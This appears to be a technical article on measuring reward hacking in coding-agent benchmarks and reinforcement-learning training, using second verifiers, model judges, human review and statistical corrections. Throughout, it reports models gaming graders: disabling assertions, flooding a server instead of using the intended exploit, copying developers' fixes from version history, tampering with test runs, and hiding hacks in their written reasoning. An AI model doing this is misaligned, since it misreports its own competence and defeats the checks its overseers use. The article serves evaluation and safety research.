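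The researchers read 34 trajectories for each judge to see why it missed hacks. Judges tended to excuse a hack if the user in the conversation had accepted the result, or if the agent had been open about what it was doing. They also attributed poor solutions to bad engineering. A judge that reads the trajectory is at a disadvantage compared with a test because it sees the agent's justification and may accept it, while a test only runs the code.

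Having several judges vote may not help much. The three best models gave the same verdict in 90.9% of cases, about as often as one model agreed with itself across three runs. If the models mostly miss the same hacks, a unanimous vote can still be wrong.

TRACE probably understates how well judges would do in a re-grade. Its 54 kinds of hack include excessive wordiness and padding code with comments, and the judges did not see the list, so part of their low score comes from disagreement about what counts as a hack. They were poor at naming stylistic hacks but good at naming hacks that modify or target tests, which are the most likely to earn a false pass.

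EvilGenie, by contrast, overstates how well judges detect hacks, because its programs are short, its judges had an explicit list of what to look for, and its hacks were often blatant. Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in large codebases, and they cite *ImpossibleBench*, in which judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench tasks than on LiveCodeBench problems. A judge's accuracy on one benchmark is a weak guide to its accuracy on another, so each re-grade needs its own sample of human verdicts to check the judge against.

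### What CAISI found in its logs

CAISI applied its judges to evaluations it had already run, and people confirmed each successful case. On SWE-bench Verified, five models had each attempted 498 tasks once. CAISI found two passes in which OpenAI's o3 had read a later version of the code, and five in which o4-mini had satisfied the tests without a general fix. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results, report these as 0.1% and 0.2% of the logs and call both figures lower bounds.

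One of the o4-mini cases is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. An assertion (a check that stops the program if a condition does not hold) failed when a set of keys overlapped with a set of values. The fix suggested in the issue was to remove the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the assertion. CAISI classed this as gaming the grader. CodeStory's SymPy patch, probably an honest mistake, also skipped a safety check. In such cases, the patch alone does not show whether the agent made a mistake or gamed the grader, but reading the agent's reasoning may help.

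These rates are much lower than those in the later audits of copied fixes, where 44% to 80% of passes used a shortcut. CAISI's agents also had internet access, so they had a similar opportunity. But the later studies used newer models, different benchmarks, and other instructions and judges, so the comparison does not show which of these caused the gap.

The rate was higher on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, where agents passed by cheating in 4.8% of logs. The agent had to attack a server through a specified vulnerability, but the scoring system checked only the effect on the server. In one task, the agent was supposed to use the vulnerability to send the server into an endless loop, but GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. Several models found loopholes in the same few of the 15 tasks, so the rate depends as much on those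 tasks as on the models.

Failed attempts were far more common than successful ones. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, all 14 models tried to guess the answer on at least one task, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files at least once, which had no effect because the benchmark restores those files before grading.

### Hack rates in Anthropic's system cards

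In its system cards, the testing reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic has compared hidden tests with a model judge, in this case a classifier, on its own private tasks. Gabor and colleagues report results from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card on a set of coding tasks chosen because they invite reward hacking. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of reward hacking was 5% according to the hidden tests and 14% according to the classifier. For Sonnet 4.5, both methods gave 1%.

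The two methods may disagree about Sonnet 4 because they measured different things. Anthropic does not say whether the 5% is a share of all attempts or only of those that passed the visible tests. It gives few details about the classifier and no figures on its accuracy. In EvilGenie, GPT-5's rates for Sonnet 4 were 4.5% without heuristics and 25.3% with them, so a classifier that counted some heuristics could easily produce a rate of 14%. Both methods gave 1% for Sonnet 4.5, which is consistent with a real decline in hacking, but at such low rates the result also depends heavily on false alarms.

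The available rates for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, come from a different kind of test, which uses coding problems that are impossible to solve. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of these problems under the ordinary prompt and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. The older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

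Impossible tasks can remove the need for a judge. *ImpossibleBench* changes the tests so that they contradict the task, so any agent that passes must have cheated. But how often a model cheats when honest work cannot succeed is a poor guide to how much of its score on ordinary tasks it earned. The rate also varies with the design of the unfair task. Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 hardcoded answers on 44% of their nine ambiguous problems, compared with roughly 0% on the impossible version of LiveCodeBench. They suggest that models are more willing to hardcode an answer that is correct but different from their own than one that is plainly wrong.

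### Whether a maintainer would accept the patch

Human reviewers can apply a broader standard than tests or a cheating detector. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a full review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories. The agents, which dated from early 2025, often wrote code that worked but that the projects could not easily use without changes.

METR picked one attempt at random for each task. Its researchers judged by hand whether the project could merge the patch (add it to the official code) without substantial further work, and compared their verdicts with the results of the developers' tests. They looked for five kinds of failure: wrong or missing core behaviour, too few tests for the new code, missing or inadequate documentation, formatting or type annotation problems, and other code quality problems.

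Stronger tests can show that the original pass was a mistake only if the patch behaves wrongly. A patch can fix the bug completely and still lack the tests or documentation that a project expects. Such a patch would stay in cell *a* of the table under a perfect behavioural test and move to cell *b* under a full review. METR attributes the unusable but working code mainly to problems with test coverage, formatting and general quality. Most of that drop therefore reflects unfinished work rather than shortcuts. The comparison covers only 18 patches, so any percentage from it would have a standard error of up to 12 points.

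In a later study, METR looked at how often project maintainers, who decide what enters the code, would approve patches that pass the tests. It expressed the result as a 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an agent completes half the time. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post about the study, reports that the horizon was 50 minutes when patches only had to pass the tests, but 8 minutes when maintainers had to approve them. The post also questions METR's view that approval rates are slowly rising.

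The horizon depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, so a sixfold drop does not mean that maintainers rejected five patches out of six. Suppose that each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success by a third under both standards. The two horizons, 8 and 50 minutes, are about 2.6 doublings apart, so on a 50-minute task the agent would pass the tests 50% of the time and win approval about 26% of the time, a gap of 24 points.

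The agent's errors would explain only part of such a gap, because maintainers also reject patches written by people, and two maintainers may disagree about the same patch. Human contributors can usually revise their work after a first review, while a recorded rollout gets a single verdict. To separate the agent's errors from the reviewers' strictness, the same maintainers need to judge human patches as well, without knowing who wrote which. The maintainers' reasons matter as much as their verdicts. A maintainer has to accept or reject each patch, whereas Wang and colleagues left most of the patches in their PatchDiff sample undecided.

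### How to score a rollout that cheated

After a judge or reviewer confirms cheating, the evaluator must decide how to handle the score. CAISI suggests discarding the affected rollouts when cheating is rare and automatically marking them as failures when it is common. It now tells agents on CVE-Bench in advance that an attempt will fail if it achieves the effect without using the specified vulnerability.

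In the invented example of 100 rollouts with 70 passes, the pass rate depends on how the evaluator scores shortcuts. This calculation assumes all 18 overturned passes were shortcuts and ignores the three rollouts that the second verifier accepted after the first failed them. If shortcuts count as failures, the pass rate is 52%. If the evaluator drops the 18 rollouts, it is 52 out of 82, or 63%. If shortcuts count as successes, it stays at 70%.

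How cheating is counted can matter far more for a time horizon. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours with those runs dropped, and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of the three robust.

Counting cheating as failure probably understates what a model can do, since agents can often solve the tasks on which they take a shortcut, while counting it as success may credit the model with work it cannot do. Dropping the runs in which the model cheated gives a fair estimate only if it would have solved those tasks as often as other tasks of the same length. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the dropped runs would have been failures, and the estimate is too high.

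## Scoring training rollouts with a second verifier

A second verifier can score a model's rollouts during reinforcement learning without affecting the training. Re-grading throughout the run shows when a gap between the two verifiers' scores appeared, perhaps early enough to stop the run and repair the original verifier. Re-grading only the finished model would show just the final gap.

### How to log the second score

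At each training step, the system saves each rollout's final product with its step number and sends a copy to the second verifier, which preferably runs on another machine. The system only logs the results, because if they influenced the reward or the choice of rollouts and tasks for training, the model could start to adapt to the second verifier.

The second verifier can score a random sample of rollouts instead of all of them. With 400 independent rollouts and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large gap between the two verifiers' pass rates. A slow or expensive verifier, such as a panel of model judges, can score a sample every few training steps.

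Each point on the two curves is an ordinary re-grade, but the rollouts at different points come from different versions of the model and often from different tasks. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a mixture of coding, command-line and office tasks, with a sampling rule that favoured tasks the model rarely solved. They warn that the training reward may not rise under this rule even as the model improves. Testing the model at regular intervals on a fixed set of held-out tasks gives a clearer trend.

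### Reading the two curves

If both pass rates rise together, the model is learning something that the second verifier also accepts. If the original rate rises while the second stalls, the second verifier is rejecting most of the additional passes. The second rate can also fall, which suggests that shortcuts are replacing solutions the model used to find. *The Verification Horizon* shows this in a run on repository tasks, where the ordinary pass rate could stay high late in training while the rate of passes without detected shortcuts dropped sharply.

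The gap can grow even when the model is not taking more shortcuts. Suppose the second verifier is slightly too strict and rejects 20% of passes throughout the run. If the original pass rate rises from 20% to 60%, the gap grows from 4 to 12 points even though the passes are as good as before. The overturn rate stays at 20%, so it is worth plotting alongside the gap.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, logged scores from two verifiers while training four small open models on programming-contest problems. The original verifier, which they call leaky, ran the tests in the same folder as the model's files. A model could pass by ending the test run early, returning an object that Python treats as equal to anything, or adding a file that changed how failures were reported. The strict verifier blocked all three tricks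 by loading the solution in a separate process, calling it directly on the same test inputs and comparing the outputs as text. Only the leaky verifier's result counted towards the reward.

In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the tricks. Over 500 training steps, the leaky pass rate rose for all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero, so almost every pass was a reward hack. Telling the models not to hack only delayed the behaviour and reduced it modestly.

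In the other version, the prompt did not mention the tricks. Instead, the models had already been trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described such behaviour as misconduct. The leaky rate again rose above the strict rate, and the three tricks accounted for most of the gap. The two Qwen models had strict rates above zero, mainly because they hardcoded test answers. Both verifiers used the same inputs, so the hardcoded answers passed both, and the gap understated the amount of hacking.

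Hu and colleagues chose problems that were hard even for contest programmers, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters, so they probably solved few of the problems honestly before training. The flat strict curve therefore does not mean that training made the models worse.

Hu and colleagues counted a program as a hack only if it passed the leaky verifier, failed the strict one and contained one of the three tricks. They required a trick because the strict verifier might reject a program for an unrelated reason. In later experiments with the trained models, they checked 400 such cases by hand and confirmed all of them. The sample contained only cases they had already labelled as hacks, so it does not show how many hacks they missed.

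A judge that relied on the models' reasoning would have missed many of these hacks. When the prompt did not include the tricks, the written reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the Qwen models' hacks and nearly all of Llama's and Gemma's.

### The same pattern without a language model

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) reproduced the gap between reward and strict score in a much simpler setting. Two basic algorithms chose answers from a fixed pool and favoured those that had earned a reward. The rewards came from faulty verifiers that checked either arithmetic answers or structured commands to software tools. Ray also logged a stricter verifier's score but did not use it as the reward. By the end, the average reward was between 0.97 and 1.00, but only 15% to 18% of the answers satisfied the strict verifier.

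Ray planted the faults and wrote the pool of answers, so these figures do not predict the gap in real training. But they show that an algorithm with no understanding of the task can exploit a faulty verifier by repeating what earned a reward.

Ray's main proposal is to look for such faults before training by fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many deliberately wrong answers and seeing which it accepts. A faulty verifier for short Python programs accepted about 56% of the incorrect ones. Ray then repaired it in steps, testing each version on a set of 100 incorrect programs. The original version accepted 55. Ignoring text that a program merely printed reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. That zero covers only the kinds of mistake Ray thought to generate, and a model in training may find others.

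### Wrongly credited criteria in medicine and science

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem outside coding. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions in medicine and science. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. During training, one model judged which criteria an answer met. A panel of three stronger models judged answers to a fixed set of test questions, but its verdicts did not affect the reward.

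Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge since the previous checkpoint were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off.

This share is an overturn rate for new credits only, so it responds quickly to what the model is currently learning. It could also rise without any growth in exploitation, because when a model runs out of real improvements, the judge's random errors make up more of the new credits. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical answers, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, which suggests that the model did get worse.

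A better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the problem. The panel then rejected 15% to 21% of new credits in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend. The HealthBench score kept improving until the end of the run.

### Two leaks found by inspection

In the MACO-RL project, agents found copies of the code they were supposed to write. One set of tasks, CodeWorld, asked them to add features to existing software, but the finished code was still present in places such as build folders and package archives. In an early run, agents used such copies in 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward, so agents that used a copy earned a reward about five times as often as agents that didn't. The researchers then removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

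*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how Poolside, a company that develops coding models, discovered a leak while training its Laguna M.1 model. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend to about 64%, an implausible result that would have put it first on the leaderboard. No other benchmark showed the jump, so the team suspected a shortcut and found that the agent was reading the developers' fix in the version history. After they removed the later history, a review of more rollouts showed agents looking for solutions on GitHub, in web archives and in package registries.

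In both cases, the evidence came from inspecting what the agents did, not from re-grading their work. Stronger tests would probably have missed both leaks, because copied code is usually correct. Both curves would have risen together, and training would have looked healthy.

Poolside's comparison between benchmarks partly served as a second verifier, although it used new rollouts on different tasks. Such a comparison can fail if the benchmarks share a weakness. Adams and colleagues found the same kind of leak in Multi-SWE-bench, so a model that had learned to search the version history could have improved its scores on both.

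### Why a rare shortcut can have a large effect

The share of rewards that come from shortcuts can understate how much they influence the model. Hu and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method in which the model makes several attempts at each task. GRPO compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group:

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

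The result *A* is the attempt's advantage. Training makes the attempt's actions more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative, and the effect is stronger the further *A* is from zero.

Suppose the model attempts a task eight times, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. If one attempt passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331, so the pass has an advantage of 0.875/0.331, or about 2.65. If seven attempts pass, the standard deviation is the same but the mean is 0.875, so each pass has an advantage of 0.125/0.331, or about 0.38. In general, if *k* of *n* attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of √((*n* − *k*)/*k*).

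| Passes among eight attempts | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Total for all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Suppose a batch contains two tasks. On one, a single attempt passes by a shortcut, and on the other, seven attempts pass honestly. The shortcut earns one of the batch's eight rewards, or 12.5%, but accounts for half of the total positive advantage. Training also slightly discourages the seven failed attempts on the first task, some of which may have been honest and nearly correct.

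An honest pass would have the same advantage of 2.65 if it were the only pass in its group. Shortcuts gain extra influence when they occur on tasks that the model otherwise fails, which is also where they are most useful. This changes once a shortcut is routine. If all eight attempts use it and pass, each has an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing more from the shortcut even though it accounts for every reward on that task. The share of rewards is therefore most likely to understate a shortcut's effect while its use is still spreading. Even then, advantage is only a rough measure of learning, since the size of an update also depends on factors such as the length of the attempt and how likely the model already was to produce it.

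Zhang and colleagues used a related method, RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other seven attempts from each attempt's reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. A lone pass has an advantage of 1, while each pass in a group with seven passes has an advantage of 0.14, so the ratio is again seven to one. Before training, a separate model had failed all eight attempts on 2,566 of the 3,122 new CodeWorld tasks, so many of the rewarded shortcuts may have been the only pass in their group. If so, the leak accounted for more than 42.84% of the learning.

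The sampling rule in MACO-RL could strengthen the effect further. A task leaves the unsolved group after its first pass, even if the agent passed by using a shortcut. Under the published formula, the system is about 20 times as likely to select a task with one pass in eight as a task with seven. If the early run used this rule, a single shortcut could lead the system to select the same leaky task repeatedly.

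### When the second verifier becomes the reward

After a second verifier exposes a shortcut, a team will want to add that verifier to the reward. This may improve training, but the model can then learn to exploit the second verifier's weaknesses too, so agreement between the two verifiers becomes weak evidence of quality. The team needs to keep another verifier out of training to check the result.

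Ray's experiment shows the problem in its simplest form. It used the strict verifier to measure correctness, so when the same verifier also supplied the reward, the gap was zero by construction.

In a more realistic case from *The Verification Horizon*, a monitor checked each trajectory for signs of shortcuts, such as opening the page with the developers' fix, and reduced the reward when it found them. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench. Each total is the sum of the two published rates below it.

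| Share of rollouts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |

A team that looked only at the ordinary pass rate would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, although it had far fewer clean passes. But the same monitor both penalised shortcuts during training and counted them afterwards. If the model had learned a shortcut that the monitor missed, the resulting passes would be counted as clean in the bottom row. The fall from 28.6% to 0.6% therefore shows that the model almost stopped using the shortcuts the monitor detects. An independent judge or a human review of the clean passes could show whether it had switched to others.

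The Qwen Team, which wrote the paper, updated the monitor during training to try to keep up with new shortcuts. After each interval, a reviewing agent read a sample of trajectories and added any recurring shortcuts to the list of patterns. The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves. These updates make the curve harder to interpret, because a drop in the clean pass rate might come from a new rule rather than a change in the model's behaviour. Rescoring the saved trajectories from earlier steps with the latest version of the monitor would hold the whole curve to one standard.

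The held-back verifier should also be of a different kind from those already in use. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel played no part in the reward, so it could reveal the errors that remained with the better training judge. But it used the same rubrics as that judge, so it could not detect faults in the rubrics. When strong judges compared answers without the rubrics, they preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Similarly, a second test suite that reuses the original test inputs can miss answers hardcoded for those inputs, as Hu and colleagues' experiment showed.

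A second verifier can lose some independence even if it never affects the reward. A team might stop a run when the second curve peaks, or train ten models and keep the one with the highest second score. The chosen model's score will then be slightly too high, because the team selected it partly for errors in its favour. This selection pressure is much weaker than that of thousands of training updates, but the final evaluation should still use a verifier that was not used to make the choice. Searching for a high score can widen a gap even without training, as Zhao and colleagues saw in the longer searches on SpecBench.

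### What repairing the verifier achieves

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated finding and repairing weaknesses in verifiers. They first moved grading to a separate container and copied the agent's output files into it. At first they deliberately copied a broad selection, which typically included the agent's whole working directory, and altered files could therefore still reach the verifier. An attacking model then read the verifier's code and tried to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeded, a second model repaired the weakness, sometimes by narrowing the selection of files, and the next attack targeted the repaired version.

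The system accepted a repair only if it passed a review, known honest solutions still passed, and a new attempt could solve the task. These checks guard against the false rejections that new tests often cause. Without them, 71.2% of ordinary attempts by Claude Opus 5 passed, compared with 91.2% when they were in place.

A small model, GPT-5.6-Luna, made the repairs on 102 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, and stronger models tested the result. The table shows how often Opus 5 passed when attempting the tasks normally and how often it succeeded when told to cheat.

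| State of the verifier | Normal attempts | Cheating without access to the verifier's code | Cheating with access to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate container only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The separate container accounts for most of the improvement against an agent that cannot read the verifier, but it barely hinders one that can. The repairs help against both, with diminishing returns. With the code visible, the first two rounds lowered the cheating success rate by 19 points, and the next 13 rounds lowered it by another 14. After the last round, Opus 5 with access to the code still cheated successfully on 71.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts.

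These figures measure what an agent can do when told to cheat, so they do not predict how often it would cheat on its own. They also vary between sets of tasks. After the repairs, Opus 5 still cheated successfully in 35.1% of its attempts without access to the code on SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks.

A model in training falls between the two kinds of attacker. It normally cannot read the verifier, but it receives a reward for each of thousands of attempts and can gradually learn what the verifier accepts. Opus 5 had only three attempts per task and no training between them, so its 12.1% success rate on Terminal-Bench may understate what a model could learn to exploit over a long training run. Zeng and colleagues did not test this, and they leave using their method during reinforcement learning to future work.

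## What share of the gap is due to shortcuts

Estimating how much of a gap comes from shortcuts takes two steps. The researcher first corrects the overturn rate for the second verifier's own mistakes, which gives the share of original passes that were bad, meaning the work did not do what the task required. The researcher then finds out how many passes involved a shortcut. Some of these will be good passes, since a copied fix usually works.

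### Correcting for the second verifier's mistakes

Call the share of bad passes *x*. The second verifier rejects a bad pass with probability *s* and a good pass with probability *f*. The overturn rate *q* therefore combines the bad passes that it rightly rejects with the good passes that it wrongly rejects:

*q* = *sx* + *f*(1 − *x*)

Solving for *x* gives the correction:

*x* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

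The calculation for METR's judge used the same formula, with 1 − *m* in place of *s*. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it assumes the judge does better than random guessing, which here means *s* is larger than *f*.

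Suppose the second verifier overturns 200 of 1,000 passes (*q* = 0.20) and catches 80% of the bad ones (*s* = 0.80). The number of bad passes then depends on how often it rejects good work.

| Chance of rejecting a good pass (*f*) | Share of bad passes (*x*) | Bad passes rejected | Good passes rejected | Bad passes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 200 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 160 | 40 | 40 |
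| 0.10 | 14% | 114 | 86 | 29 |

In the last row, 86 of the 200 overturned passes (43%) are correct work. At *f* = 0.20, false rejections would account for the whole overturn rate and the estimate would fall to zero.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If Yao and colleagues' audit had *s* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.10, then 34.9% of the passes would have been bad, close to the 34.4% that the audit overturned.

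A researcher cannot borrow these error rates from another study, because two audits of the same benchmark may need very different corrections. On DeepSWE, Yao and colleagues overturned 43.5% of passes, while Rajan confirmed 0.9% as wrong. Suppose that 20% of passes were bad in both audits. Then Yao and colleagues' tests would have rejected at least 29% of the good passes, and Rajan's review would have caught fewer than 5% of the bad ones.

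### Measuring the error rates

Estimating *s* takes a set of patches that people have confirmed as bad, and estimating *f* takes a set that they have confirmed as good. These sets are usually small, and Lee and colleagues show how the uncertainty in them carries over to the corrected figure. With *n* re-graded passes, *g* known good patches and *b* known bad ones, the standard error of *x* is approximately

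√[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *x*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*g* + *x*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*b*] / (*s* − *f*)

With 100 known patches of each kind, the 20% estimate in the table has a standard error of 3.1 points. Re-grading 10,000 passes instead of 1,000 would reduce the error only to 2.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the known patches, especially the good ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten cases of each kind and using it to decide how to divide the remaining reviews. In this example, roughly two-thirds of the reviews should go to good patches.

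This formula, like the one for the gap's standard error, treats passes as independent, although passes on the same task may share a flaw. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in measuring how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. It calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers, along with the judge's error rates. Researchers re-grading code could resample whole tasks in the same way.

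The correction's main assumption, according to that study, is that the judge's error rates stay the same across all the material. This may well be false for code. A verifier that catches 80% of crude mistakes may catch few subtle ones, and bad patches that a model was asked to write may be easier to detect than those that agents submit when working on real tasks.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge recognised about a fifth of the defect patterns in conversations with transaction agents. If such a judge reported a 10% defect rate with no false alarms, the true rate would be about 50%. The paper offers this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it measured how many patterns the judge recognised, not how many individual cases it caught. It also argues that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked some cases independently.

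A low *s* also makes the estimate sensitive to small errors, because the correction divides by *s* − *f*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. If *s* is 0.30 and *f* is 0.10, a 1-point error in the overturn rate changes the estimated share of bad passes by 5 points.

An incomplete verifier can still be useful if someone has measured how much it misses. On three of their five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues tested a lightweight version of their audit that cost 15.4% as much as the full audit and found 72.4% of the bad passes the full audit found. If the lightweight version added no false rejections, dividing its overturn rate by 0.724 would give the full audit's overturn rate, including any errors the full audit made.

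### Shortcuts among good and bad passes

The share of passes overturned by re-grading does not show how the agent produced them. Suppose re-grading overturns 200 of 1,000 passes, and reviewers read the trajectories of those 200 and classify 60 as shortcuts. Shortcuts then account for 30% of the overturned passes and 6% of all passes.

The reviewers find that the agent copied the developers' fix in 10% of the 800 passes that the second verifier upheld.

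| Second verdict | Passes | Shortcuts found | Share of all 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned | 200 | 60 | 6% |
| Upheld | 800 | 80 | 8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |

In this example, counting only the shortcuts among the overturned passes would miss 57% of all shortcuts. Correcting for *s* and *f* would not reveal the missed ones, because the copied patches are good. Treating the 20% overturn rate as the shortcut rate would overstate the problem. In practice, many more shortcuts may be hidden, since the audits of copied fixes found shortcuts in 44% to 80% of passes.

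Reading 1,000 trajectories takes a lot of work, so reviewers will normally read a random sample from each group. If they read 100 from each, the standard error is 4.6 points for the overturned group's 30% rate and 3 points for the upheld group's 10% rate. The upheld group is four times as large, so it contributes more to the error of the total, 2.4 points compared with 0.9. The combined standard error is 2.6 points, which gives a 95% interval for the total of about 9% to 19%. Reviewing about 145 upheld passes and 55 overturned ones would reduce the standard error slightly, to 2.3 points.

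Reviewing only the overturned passes would give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Reviewers would also need to check more than a handful of the upheld passes. If they found no shortcuts in 50 of them, the true rate among upheld passes could still be close to 6%. That would mean almost 50 undetected shortcuts, compared with 60 in the overturned group.

### Correct work that the original tests rejected

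The calculations so far start from rollouts that passed the original verifier. Original verifiers also reject correct work, and the gap shrinks when a second verifier accepts it. In the invented table of 100 rollouts, the second verifier overturned 18 passes and accepted 3 failures. If it had accepted 18 failures, the gap would have been zero, even though 36 verdicts would have changed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests how common such false rejections may be on hard tasks. The company selected 138 of the 500 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. In 18.8%, the tests checked for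 functions that the description did not mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

One task asked for an improvement to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import get_annotation, a function the developers created for their own solution. The task description never mentions that name, so a valid solution that organises the code differently fails before the tests can check its behaviour. In another task, the developers had fixed three SymPy bugs at once, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one.

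The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI had picked tasks that a model often failed. That figure is also a share of tasks, not of correct rollouts.

Unfair tests favour an agent that remembers the developers' fix as well as one that copies it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a parameter named exactly edit_only, which the task description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A fairer second verifier would accept both GPT-5.2's solution and an honest one without that name, so the re-grade would raise the honest agent's score and leave GPT-5.2's unchanged.

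OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken, while human engineers, five for each task, judged 249 (34.1%) broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

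Many tests were too strict, including one that required two spaces at the start of a line where the instructions showed only one. Others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this weak coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), and the agents chose it in 4.1% (about 30). The true number may be higher, because the audit relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to expose an overly strict test than a weak one.

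The best models had reached 80.3% on these tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. It might have passed them because the tests were weak, because it guessed an unstated detail, or because it knew the developers' fix.

Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, also examined SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found that the verifiers gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the trials it reviewed. That error rate alone doesn't determine the gap. If 33 of 100 verdicts are wrong, the gap is 33 points when all the errors are false acceptances, −33 when they are all false rejections, and about zero when they are evenly split. Datacurve was promoting a competing benchmark, and VentureBeat did not treat the finding as settled.

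### Higher pass rates on weakly tested tasks

Rajan looked for the effect of weak tests in published scores, without re-grading, using 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. In an audit of 49 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 had tried to write incorrect patches that would still pass the original tests, and it succeeded on 14 tasks. If agents benefit from weak tests, they should pass those 14 tasks more often than the other 35. After adjusting for difficulty, pass rates were 14.14 percentage points higher on the 14 weakly tested tasks (95% confidence interval 11.80 to 16.48). The difference was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions.

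The interval is much too narrow because Rajan combined the 134 submissions as if they were independent studies, when they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 tasks happen to be easier than the other 35, they are probably easier for most agents. Adding more submissions averages out chance variation in each agent's results, but not the chance involved in which tasks fell into each group.

The published figures make it possible to check how much this matters. The interval extends 2.34 points on each side of the average, so the standard error is 1.19 points. Averaging 134 independent results divides the standard error by √134, or about 11.6, so each submission must have had a standard error of about 13.8 points. This is close to the 14.5 points expected when comparing 14 tasks with 35 at pass rates near 70%, calculated as √(0.21/14 + 0.21/35). If all the submissions had solved the same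 tasks, together they would contain no more information than one, and the interval would run from about −13 to 41 points.

Real submissions differ, so the true uncertainty lies between these extremes. But the submissions seem to share much of their error. If the true difference were 14 points and the errors were independent and about as large, around 21 submissions should have shown a negative difference by chance, but only 11 showed a zero or negative one. Rajan originally took this consistency as a sign that the effect was general, but agents that attempt the same tasks would tend to agree even if weak tests made no difference.

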